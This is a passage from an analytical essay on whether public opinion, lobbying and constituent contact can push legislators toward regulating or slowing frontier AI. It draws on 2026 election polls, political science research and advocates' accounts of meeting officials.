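The polls above measure whether people agree, not how much the issue matters to them. The highest figure for AI's weight in the 2026 midterm elections comes from NBC's exit poll. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in that poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half, but describes the subject as "AI data centers" and adds that it was not the most crucial issue. Many of these voters may have been thinking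 about a data center near their homes rather than AI research.

AI ranks much lower when voters have to choose among issues. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked 3,000 midterm voters to pick the five issues that mattered most to their vote. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living, 39 per cent jobs and the economy, 34 per cent healthcare, 33 per cent Social Security and Medicare, 33 per cent corruption, and 30 per cent immigration. AI was not among the leading issues it listed. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican firm Cygnal found AI last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. NBC's exit polls found that voters were most concerned with economics, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026).

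The numbers are compatible because a voter can call many issues major factors but only one the most important. Cygnal's respondents had voted on other issues, but they still wanted action on AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the low rankings understate the issue's importance. In an NBC poll that October, 3 per cent named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. The article suggests that nobody would have named them in 2024. It adds that voters mainly fear higher electricity prices, so some of the anger over data centres shows up in polls as anger about the cost of living. That is plausible, but a law that made data centres pay for their own power might then satisfy those voters without slowing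 AI research.

Even 3 per cent could matter in a close race. The legislator in the earlier example won by 10,000 votes out of 300,000 and would lose if just over 5,000 supporters switched. Three per cent of those 300,000 voters is 9,000 people, and if they divide like the rest of the district, about 4,650 of them supported her. She would still win narrowly if all of them switched. At Cygnal's 1 per cent, she would be at little risk. Voters also need a better alternative to switch to, and few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI.

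Before the election, congressional staff also expected the cost of living to matter far more to voters than AI. They were about right, although officials often misread their voters. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Ninety-three per cent included the cost of living, and 6 per cent included AI or data centres.

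### Whether policy follows opinion

Pessimists usually cite *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page collected 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed the change.

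Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people predicted policy when considered alone, but had almost no effect once the statistical model also included the views of the affluent and of interest groups. In that model, going from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised the chance of a policy change by about 76 percentage points. The same shift raised it by about 56 points among interest groups and by 3 points among middle-income people, a figure they could not distinguish from zero. On their account, ordinary people often get what they want, but mainly because richer people want it too.

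Critics replied that the model was trying to separate the effects of two groups' preferences, which rarely differ. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) ran the method on simulated data and found that it badly underestimated the influence of average citizens. By contrast, Gilens had reported in *Affluence and Influence* (2012) that when the two groups differed by at least ten points, policy followed the affluent and not the middle.

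This dispute has limited bearing on AI because it is mostly about the influence of rich versus middle-income voters, whereas the pessimists fear organised companies. The critics did much less to weaken the finding on interest groups. They also did not dispute that American government is slow to change anything. In Gilens and Page's data, changes that 80 per cent of the public favoured happened about 43 per cent of the time, and changes that a bare majority favoured happened about 30 per cent of the time.

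State governments, which have passed most American AI law, seem to follow public opinion more closely, but imperfectly. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies. States with more support for a policy were much more likely to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. It matched more often on issues that got more public attention.

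### Quiet and loud issues

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper put voters' attention at the centre of his theory of business power. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules are technical and voters rarely pay attention to them. Politicians therefore gain little by learning the subject and leave it to people who already know it, most of whom work for or with the companies. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, which Culpepper attributes more to their lobbying capacity and politicians' deference to their expertise than to campaign donations.

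Once an issue draws wide public attention, a politician can win votes by taking on the companies, and deferring to them becomes risky. In Culpepper's contrasting case, executive pay, managers cared just as much about the issue, but the public was angry and managers had less control over the result. Popular causes that draw wide attention can still fail, as background checks at American gun shows did. But the opposition there included millions of gun owners who vote, and the few AI companies have no comparable following.

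Only some questions about limiting frontier research attract much public attention. A proposed data centre outside town can easily anger people, and local voters have mostly said no. Few people outside the industry can follow a debate about whether a cap should count the operations used to refine a model after its main training run. A campaign might therefore win a high-profile vote on the principle of a limit but lose the less visible argument over definitions, especially if the statute leaves those to officials.

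Culpepper's evidence comes from company law in a handful of countries, and cause and effect may be reversed, since issues sometimes attract public attention because politicians have already decided to fight over them. Advocates who draw more attention to AI may also make it a partisan issue and lose the Republican support that polls now show.

### Opposite lessons from the same majority

Polls find that 60 to 80 per cent of voters in both parties support regulating AI, but most of that support is for rules of some kind. Support for stopping more powerful systems is much smaller when respondents can choose milder rules, and few voters rank any AI regulation above the price of groceries. Some optimists conclude from the large majorities that officials must eventually give way, but a legislator could probably satisfy most of these voters by passing a transparency law and telling them truthfully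 that she had regulated AI.

The record is too short to show that public opinion is powerless. Some pessimists conclude that it is, because Pew has found about half the public more concerned than excited about AI since 2023, yet no American law has limited how powerful a model anyone may build. But suppose a slowdown had the same chance of being adopted as other proposals with 80 per cent support, about 43 per cent over four years. Four years without one would still be more likely than not. Someone who began by thinking it 50 per cent likely that the cause was hopeless should raise that only to about 64 per cent after seeing that result, and polls don't show 80 per cent support for a firm limit anyway.

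The pessimists also leave out cases in which the companies wanted a change and failed to get it. Only 16 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, and the attempt in Congress to halt state regulation in 2025 failed. But its opponents only had to block a change, as the companies do when someone proposes a cap.

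## What people who lobby officials report

Several people who have lobbied officials about advanced AI say it was easier than they expected. The legislators and staff they met knew little about the subject, had few fixed opinions and were often glad to have it explained. If these advocates are right, officials do not simply side with whoever presses them hardest, as the simplest version of the pessimists' theory assumes. Grace complained in 2022 that people worried about AI usually dismissed the idea of slowing it without much thought, yet enthusiastically took on equally daunting technical research problems. Since then a number of advocates have lobbied officials, though most asked for something milder than a slowdown.

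### Meetings with legislators and their staff

*Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, discusses 50 to 70 meetings that Akash Wasil held in May and June 2023. Wasil worked for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had little policy experience. He first consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI governance. Most had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent figure told him not to go. He went anyway, sent a mass email to staff who handled technology policy, and was surprised by how many replied.

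Wasil talked about the risk of extinction, outlined a licensing system for frontier AI and asked the people he met, most of them fairly junior, what they thought. He had expected them to call the risk science fiction, but many found it plausible and some were already worried. Few planned to do anything about it. In about one office in ten, staff said their member might introduce a bill or take a leading part in someone else's. About four of the people he met (roughly 7 per cent), three Democrats and a Republican, cared a great deal about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

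In Britain, a policy adviser at ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the superintelligence ban, briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement that acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. One in three agreed, although people had warned the group that no legislator would back such strong wording.

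Public support is better evidence that a legislator has been persuaded than a compliment is, because colleagues and reporters can see it. But it still commits the legislator to little. ControlAI wanted licences for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and a regulator with the power to prohibit superintelligence, and a legislator could endorse "targeted regulation" without accepting either. Alex Sobel committed himself to much more when he introduced the group's proposed ban as a bill.

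ControlAI also had one employee lobbying the Canadian Parliament. He assembled a cross-party group of MPs who signed a similar statement, and a series of hearings on superintelligence followed, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank. Hearings record officials' questions and companies' answers, but they don't oblige anyone to act.

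The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied in Washington for longer, holding more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Its main proposal was a licensing law with independent audits and emergency powers, but Congress never created the licensing system. Each year CAIP also drafted smaller measures, such as protection for whistleblowers. Three offices accepted its changes to bills they were drafting, one of which gave a safety office more power. CAIP endorsed about a dozen other bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases.

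Staff were much less receptive to a halt. CAIP's executive director reported that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research usually produced "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". He guessed that Congress would consider a unilateral US moratorium only after protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, large enough to make headlines on most days for months. He thought a smaller movement might be enough if Britain, the European Union and China had credibly agreed to join. He had not studied the question and called this speculation. At least two members of Congress have since put their names to a ban, in the Sanders-Casar bill. But his report is the most direct evidence about a slowdown from any of these advocates, and it supports the pessimists' view.

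CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee blamed both the group's own mistakes, including hasty hiring and disagreements about strategy, and donors who preferred research to advocacy. The same person wrote that "we don't really know" whether the work had made a difference.

In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the director explained that CAIP mainly aimed to have legislation ready, and familiar to staff, when a crisis came. He was not especially hopeful that Congress would pass it sooner, so the lack of a law doesn't prove that the strategy failed. But a group preparing for a crisis, and its donors, can go for years without finding out whether the preparation was useful.

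### Success in state capitals

Sneha Revanur founded the advocacy group Encode when she was 15. Six years later, it had helped pass two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In *Sneha Revanur on how a small team of activists helped pass America’s…*, Qureshi (2026) interviewed her about how Encode did this. Encode began as a network of unpaid students. When it struggled to turn their energy into results, it started bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy.

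Much of Revanur's case rests on SB 1047, a California bill that Encode cosponsored and the governor vetoed in 2024. She says the campaign gave Encode a working relationship with the office of the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, and got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI. It also led the governor to convene a group of experts, whose recommendations on transparency and whistleblowers became the core of SB 53. Encode negotiated for SB 53 to cover models that companies use internally and have not released.

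That last result is unusually specific, and other participants could confirm or dispute it. The rest of her explanation is harder to test, as is her motto, "If you do everything, you will win". If a passed bill counts as a success and a failed bill as preparation for the next one, almost any outcome would support the strategy.

Wiener and Alex Bores, one of the New York law's sponsors, already wanted to regulate the large AI companies, so advocates did not have to convert them. This makes the laws weaker evidence that advocates can persuade officials. It also suggests that a campaign may not need many converts, because one legislator who understands the subject can write a serious bill, and most of those who vote for it may never have thought hard about extinction.

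Revanur concedes that many companies were already writing the safety plans that the new laws require. She values the laws mainly because they give well-resourced states experience regulating AI, so those states could act quickly if Congress did not. They might then adopt rules that delay new models, but neither law does so now. Her experience is good evidence that a small group can help regulate AI companies, but only indirect evidence that such a group could slow them down.

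Other advocates are similarly hopeful about the states. *Actually, State AI Legislation Is Good*, an essay from a group that works on state policy, rejects the idea that large sums of industry money will inevitably frighten state legislators, though it accepts that such threats have worked before. *The $100 Million Tell* calls state fights over AI safety "very much winnable" without a $100 million budget. It argues that nobody spends that much on lobbying if the debate is already settled in their favour.

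The companies' spending suggests that they see some chance of losing, but that chance could be small. In the earlier worked example, the five firms together had $10 billion at stake, so spending $100 million would pay for itself if it reduced their chance of defeat by just over one percentage point.

Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, also thinks officials can change course fast. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026) quotes him as saying that politicians claim to lead but usually follow voters, and that "they will move very quickly if they see voter sentiment on it". If he is right, officials can be persuaded, but the people who most need persuading are their voters. Most voters already favour regulation, but few base their vote on it.

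### From awareness to a champion

Officials described as "persuaded" range from those who no longer laugh at an idea to those who would risk their careers for it. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA distinguishes degrees of support on a four-level scale. The highest level is the champion, an official who devotes time and political credit to a cause rather than merely agreeing with it. He also estimates how many current members of Congress have reached some of the levels.

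| Level | The official's position | Members of Congress, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: aware | Knows that serious people think there is a big problem | 40 at Level 0 or 1 |
| 1: convinced | Believes that AI poses an existential risk | Included in the 40 |
| 2: engaged | Actively pushes for protection against that risk | No estimate |
| 3: champion | Pushes for it even alone or at some cost | About 3 |

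The 40 are members who have publicly discussed either loss of control over AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most mental work. They make up about 7 per cent of Congress. Only a handful had done so in early 2023, and the number has doubled roughly every five and a half months. For his count of champions, he cites Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who introduced a bill to require tests of frontier systems before release, and Senator Sanders. Representative Casar has since sponsored the superintelligence ban, which probably makes him a fourth.

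The larger figure counts members who have mentioned AGI, which they can do because they fear it or because they want the United States to build it before China does. If the number kept doubling at the same rate, every member of Congress would have discussed AGI by about spring 2028, but there might still be no majority for a cap on training. The smaller figure is one person's judgement, but it is closer to what a campaign needs to know. Three or four champions can introduce bills, but passing them takes far more votes.

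He says the typical senior policymaker he meets, mostly in Europe and at international bodies, has not reached even Level 0. He also cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who found that ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small change. He infers that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, will achieve almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people.

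The comparison with voters may be too pessimistic. Voters often have long-held opinions on the subjects canvassers raise, whereas many of the staff Wasil met had hardly thought about AI. The staff may have been easier to persuade, but the next visitor with a different message may have changed their minds back just as easily.

### Why a friendly meeting can mislead

A college student who has lobbied congressional staff warns that staff are so good at making people feel heard that visitors leave believing the office is on their side. The student thinks people in AI safety rely too much on argument because a good pitch can win funding in Silicon Valley. Congressional offices hear all day from people with urgent problems, hidden motives or conspiracy theories. Staff therefore pass an issue up only when people they already trust say it is important, and they also check what friendly interest groups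 would think.

The student's example is Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose support was critical to the 2025 attempt to halt state AI regulation. Blackburn had campaigned on protecting children online and was close to accepting a compromise that seemed to preserve that protection. Opponents collected more than a hundred signatures from children's safety groups, and lawyers produced an analysis showing that the compromise would not work as she believed. She turned against it, and the Senate rejected the halt 99 to 1. The lawyers' argument clearly mattered, but it concerned an issue she already cared about and reached her when she had to decide.

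Wasil and the ControlAI adviser both knew they could mistake politeness for interest. Each looked for actions that required some effort or commitment from the official, such as introducing them to a colleague, sending them a draft bill for comment or publicly supporting a campaign. Wasil saw such actions from only a minority of offices.

An office that agrees to a meeting may also have little power. A commenter on the dialogue by Akash and hath had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, and argued that the weakest members are the easiest to reach because they want to look influential and their staff see as many people as possible. The commenter guessed that a fifth of members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and complained that Wasil had not mentioned committee chairs. Wasil agreed that chairs were extremely important. He added that many bills die in committee because no member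 there makes them a priority, so a bill also needs a member on the right committee who will push for it.

ControlAI's success rate has a similar limitation, because it covers only people who accepted a briefing. If, for illustration, the group had written to 700 parliamentarians to get 70 meetings, the 23 or so who then gave their support would be a third of those briefed but only about 3 per cent of those invited. Some of those who did not meet the group would have been too busy, and some would have thought the subject absurd. The adviser found that repeated polite reminders brought in people who had not answered at first, so a lack of reply did not always mean a refusal.

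An official who sincerely agrees with an advocate may still change position before a vote. The meeting takes less than an hour, and the official hears only one side. By the time of a vote on a training cap, party leaders will have stated their preference, companies will have warned about China, and the official may need the committee chair's help on another bill. None of the advocates reports how the officials they met later voted on limiting frontier research, because legislatures have held almost no such votes.

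Some of the gap appears well before a vote. Several staff who told Wasil they were worried about extinction said they were glad somebody else was working on it. In Australia, an advocate sent a single email, met the assistant minister for defence and asked him to write to a colleague in support of an AI safety institute. The minister said he would. The advocate concluded that advocacy might be the easiest way to make progress in AI safety, but a promise to write a letter is weak evidence for that.

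### Who writes these accounts

People whose emails go unanswered seldom publish essays about it, so the accounts that exist probably make access look easier than it is. Former CAIP staff are a partial exception, since they described its closure and some of its mistakes. But they were also arguing that donors should spend more on advocacy, and one of them hoped to see a successor to CAIP. The head of CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of work, wants at least as many advocates as researchers in American AI governance, and he tells readers to discount his views because of his job. Wasil recommended giving money to CAIP and disclosed that a friend was helping to lead it.

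Such disclosures are a reason to trust these people's descriptions of what happened, but they are less help in judging whether the meetings caused it. Some of the interest Wasil found would have been there without him. Shortly before and during his visit, ChatGPT had made AI a fashionable subject, and leading scientists and AI executives had signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Wasil, who had helped draft the statement, judged that work more than a hundred times as useful as many other things he does. He also doubted that he could have got so many meetings on any other subject.

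Suppose 23 parliamentarians supported ControlAI's statement after a briefing, but 18 of them would have done so within a year anyway because of the news or a colleague's example. The briefings would then have won five supporters and gained the other 18 sooner. If only three would have supported it without a briefing, the briefings would have won 20. The adviser would have had much the same experience in both cases. To tell which case was true, someone would have to compare officials who were briefed with similar officials who were not, preferably choosing at random whom to brief.

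### Objections and the price of access

Practitioners are better placed to say which objections officials raise. Several officials told the ControlAI adviser that executives talk about extinction to attract investors. He replied that scientists with no investors to attract gave the same warning, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking skills, in 2026, officials also asked the head of CeSIA whether it was just hype. Those who took it seriously mostly worried about cyberattacks, not loss of control.

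Other objections came from unfamiliarity. One British staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project whose risks were unacceptable. Others thought that engineers must have programmed everything an AI system does. The adviser explained that developers train these systems on data and do not write their behaviour line by line. Some officials thought the effort was hopeless, since governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. In Washington, staff asked Wasil how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China, and whether he had a draft bill. He did not have one and wished he did.

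These reports are fairly credible because advocates have little reason to invent objections, and those in different countries heard similar ones. Most of the objections concern fact or design, which an advocate can at least try to answer. But an official who fears losing a donor is unlikely to say so to a stranger, so the objections officials raise in meetings may make company influence look less important than it is.

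The accounts also show that getting a first meeting is easier than keeping an official's attention. An email and several reminders can be enough to get a meeting, and the ControlAI adviser started without insider connections. But a British MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents, and CAIP's director estimated that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Congress has 535 voting members, so CAIP's 406 meetings over two years averaged fewer than one per office.

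Companies can afford to meet officials far more often than other groups can. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 were with civil society groups and one was with academics.

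Opposing a company can also have personal consequences. After Encode filed a court brief against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, and a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home while he was eating dinner with his wife. Revanur told Qureshi that staff feared their conversations with legislators would leak. The story also brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. Revanur kept her public response measured because she expected to face OpenAI's lobbyists in every state.

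Advocates who soften their message to get a hearing also risk obscuring the dangers they want officials to address. Wasil usually listed loss of control among other dangers and later thought he should have stressed it more. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had previously called for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk because the organisers feared that officials would stop reading, and CeSIA declined to sign. An official can agree with such a document without accepting that advanced AI is dangerous or that anyone should slow it.

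ControlAI's experience suggests that being blunt with officials does less harm than many advocates fear, at least in Britain. Another advocate who has met elected officials says colleagues are often surprised when someone states the danger with conviction and it works. The student disagrees and recommends first helping officials with deepfakes and online safety to earn their trust. Each approach could work with different officials, and nobody in these accounts tried both on comparable groups.

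### Whether officials stay open-minded

Wasil found in 2023 that Congress had no settled positions on AI, and he wondered how long that would last. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan at first, with partisan divisions emerging later. One advocate blames the divisions on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, arguing that it gave Republicans a reason to oppose some of the safety community's proposals by adopting them. In Britain, the ControlAI adviser expected large differences between the parties but found that an official's background, such as technical training or experience of regulation, usually mattered more than party.

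CAIP's director thought Republican opposition was shallower than it looked, and attributed it to a general dislike of regulation and a wish to reject everything Biden had done. He wrote in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* that the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks but were waiting for the Trump administration's official position. Senator Hawley, a Republican, did not wait, and sponsored his bill on testing while the administration was moving in the opposite direction. Most of his colleagues have more to lose from a quarrel with the president, however well an advocate's meeting with their staff goes.

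## Experiments on elected officials

Advocates rarely know what an official would have done without a meeting. They can't find out by comparing the officials who met them with those who declined, because officials who already like an idea are more likely to make time for someone promoting it. Suppose a campaigner writes to 100 legislators and 40 agree to meet. Of those 40, 30 later vote for the campaigner's bill, as do 20 of the 60 who declined. The bill gets votes from 75 per cent of the first group and 33 per cent of the second, but that gap could appear even if the meetings changed no votes.

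Random assignment solves this problem. The campaigner draws lots to choose 50 of the 100 legislators and approaches only those. The two groups should be alike on average in party, opinions and ambition, and in things nobody measured. If the chosen 50 vote for the bill more often than the other 50, either the campaign or luck caused the difference. The comparison has to include all of the chosen 50, because leaving out those who refused a meeting would bring back the original problem.

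Legislatures are small, so experiments on them can easily miss modest effects. With 50 legislators in each group and a bill that half of them support, luck alone typically produces a gap in support of about ten percentage points between the groups. The campaigner would need a gap of about 20 points to be confident that the campaign had any effect.

### Messages from voters

Daniel Bergan, who studies political communication at Michigan State University, has run two such experiments in real campaigns. The first, reported in *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), took place in New Hampshire, where the American Cancer Society wanted a law requiring smoke-free workplaces, as he recounts in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws*. The experiment randomly assigned some legislators to receive emails from supporters of the bill. According to *Writing your representatives*, an online review of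 this research, an average of about three messages per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points.

New Hampshire's unusual legislature may explain how only three emails could do that. Its House has 400 members for about 1.4 million people, or one for every 3,500, so a member may know the person who emails her. Members earn $100 a year and mostly have no staff of their own, so they probably read their own email. A member of the US House represents more than 700,000 people and has staff to handle mail.

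The second experiment concerned a 2011 bill that would make every public school in Michigan adopt a policy against bullying. Bergan and Rick Cole ran it with a school health organisation that supported the bill (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm connected them straight away. Some legislators were due to get 22 calls, some 33 and some 65, while a control group got none. Legislators due to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those in the control group.

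Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators so rarely hear from voters that a handful of calls is enough. If he is right, a small group could get most of the benefit of a phone campaign, and a company that paid for thousands of calls would gain little more. The assumption in the earlier worked example, that every extra $10 million buys the same amount of influence, would then be wrong for phone calls.

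The main result is also less certain than it looks. Michigan has 148 legislators, and the House passed its version of the bill by 88 votes to 18, according to Talking Points Memo's *Michigan House Passes Anti-Bullying Bill* (2011). With that level of support and two groups of 74, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about six points. A gap of 12 points is just large enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If the true effect were five points, the experiment would pass that test only when luck exaggerated the effect. Small studies that report large effects therefore tend to overstate them, and journals are less likely to publish small studies that find no effect.

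### Telling legislators what their voters think

Phone calls can influence a legislator by showing her that voters care, or by correcting a mistake about what they want. Such mistakes are common. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), by David Broockman and Christopher Skovron, draws on surveys of 3,765 state politicians in 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, thought their voters were much more conservative than those voters really were. Broockman and Skovron suggest that this may be partly because Republican voters had contacted legislators more often than other voters had. In an article for Bridge Michigan, Bergan reports a similar mistake among legislative staff, 91 per cent of whom underestimated public support for a gun control measure.

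In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote* (2011), Butler and Nickerson tested whether accurate information about local opinion would change legislators' votes. They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. The survey averaged about 150 people for each of the state's 70 House districts, which would measure opinion only to within about eight points either way. Legislators apparently learned something new even from these rough figures.

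Alexander Coppock later reanalysed the experiment and concluded that the full effect was nearly twice as large, because legislators who received the figures had influenced colleagues with similar views. He then found an error in his code and withdrew the claim for lack of evidence in a correction, *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2016). The experiment's original finding does not depend on that claim.

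Advocates have adopted the method. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the education campaign group 50CAN, recommends surveying constituents to influence legislators. This could help people who want AI slowed, since a legislator who assumes that her voters dislike regulation might change her mind on seeing that most of them want more of it. But most voters prefer mandatory standards to a ban, so a survey that offered both would probably encourage her to stop at standards.

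### Briefings from staff and lobbyists

The advocates in the previous section mostly tried to explain a problem and propose a solution, rather than report what voters thought. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, tested this kind of persuasion by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on pending bills. The research raised cosponsorship, in which a legislator publicly adds her name to a bill, by 60 per cent, but this was only about five percentage points because fewer than one legislator in ten usually cosponsored such a bill. One briefing criticised the bill it covered, and it reduced both cosponsorship and votes for that bill.

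Zelizer also studied whether a briefing affects legislators who do not attend it. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he reported two experiments in a state legislature and found that members took cues from colleagues. This is better evidence than the withdrawn claim about New Mexico, and it suggests that persuading one well-placed member could lead a few others to support the same position.

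A member of the legislature's own staff gave the briefings in the 2018 study. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested whether lobbyists could do the same. They ran four experiments in two states with three lobbyists who had good relationships with legislators. They measured support by cosponsorship in the first experiment and by supportive tweets in the other three, which mostly concerned state budget items that legislators do not vote on separately.

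| Experiment | Lobbyist and method | Support in control group | Support in lobbied group | Estimated effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, southern state | Disabled veteran, in person, on 16 veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 2016, northern state | College lobbyist, two emails with a research sheet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 2017, northern state | Same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
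| 2018, northern state | Head of a colleges' association, by email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so lobbying is unlikely to have raised support by much more than three points in any of the first three experiments. This is stronger evidence than a single small study would provide. But an increase of three points would have doubled the number of supportive tweets, so the tweet experiments can't rule out an effect that a lobbyist would value. In the second and third experiments, the control group also received the request to tweet, but not the research, so these experiments tested only whether adding evidence makes a request more effective.

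In the southern state, a staff member gave the same briefings as the veteran to a different set of legislators. Support in that group was 26.7 per cent, more than ten points above the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust information from non-partisan staff and are wary of it from lobbyists. But by chance, the staff member had more often presented two bills that were popular anyway. After they allowed for this, the gap fell to four points with a standard error of about three, so luck could easily explain it. Zelizer's 2018 study gives separate evidence that staff briefings work, but the evidence that they work better than a lobbyist's is weak.

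Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues discuss fit the idea that the source of a message matters. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that when lobbyists took legislators' staff to dinner, the legislators' public support for a budget item rose by 12 points, while the same request made in the capitol building had no such effect.

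The experiments that found no effect also left out some of the most important legislators. Camp and colleagues excluded party leaders from the northern experiments, in one case because the lobbyist could not risk leaving any leader unlobbied. The last experiment also excluded important committee leaders. Most of the lobbying came late, when the content of the bills was nearly final. Lobbyists may have more influence when a sponsor is drafting a bill or a chair is deciding whether to schedule it. This is hard to test with an experiment because a committee has only one chair, so there is no comparison group.

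### Who gets a meeting

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomized experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to each meet about a dozen local CREDO members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these CREDO members had given money to political campaigns. The group's email described them as "local campaign donors" to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "local constituents" to the other 127. Nothing in the email suggested that they had given to that legislator.

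| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" | Probability of so large a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Policy aide, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 0.17 |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

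"Donors" were only slightly more likely than "constituents" to get any meeting, and chance could explain the difference. They were much more likely to be offered a meeting with a member or chief of staff. Eight of the 64 offices offered one to "donors", compared with three of the 127 that heard from "constituents". Because so few offices offered these meetings, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

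This helps explain why advocates such as Wasil found meetings easy to get but mostly met junior staff. It also supports the pessimists, since AI executives can offer an office far more than a vague reference to past donations. But Kalla and Broockman note that the email's wording may have worked partly by suggesting that the group cared more about the bill. They also found no sign that better access produced more support. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, the same share in each group, but that is too few to tell whether meeting someone senior made a difference.

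### Twelve points in a chamber of 100

The Michigan experiment gives a rough idea of when persuasion would change a bill's outcome. If voters' calls make each legislator 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill, a campaign that reaches all 100 members of a chamber gains about 12 votes. Camp and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect of at most about three points for lobbyists, which would gain three votes. In the table, a bill is assumed to need 51 votes.

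| Votes without the campaign | With a 12-point effect | With a 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 47, fails | 38, fails |
| 45 | 57, passes | 48, fails |
| 49 | 61, passes | 52, passes |
| 60 | 72, passes anyway | 63, passes anyway |

The larger effect would change the result only if the bill would otherwise get 39 to 50 votes, and the smaller one only if it would get 48 to 50. Ending debate in the US Senate takes 60 votes, so the larger effect would matter there if the bill started with 48 to 59. In a committee of nine, the larger effect would be worth about one vote, enough to save a bill about to lose five to four.

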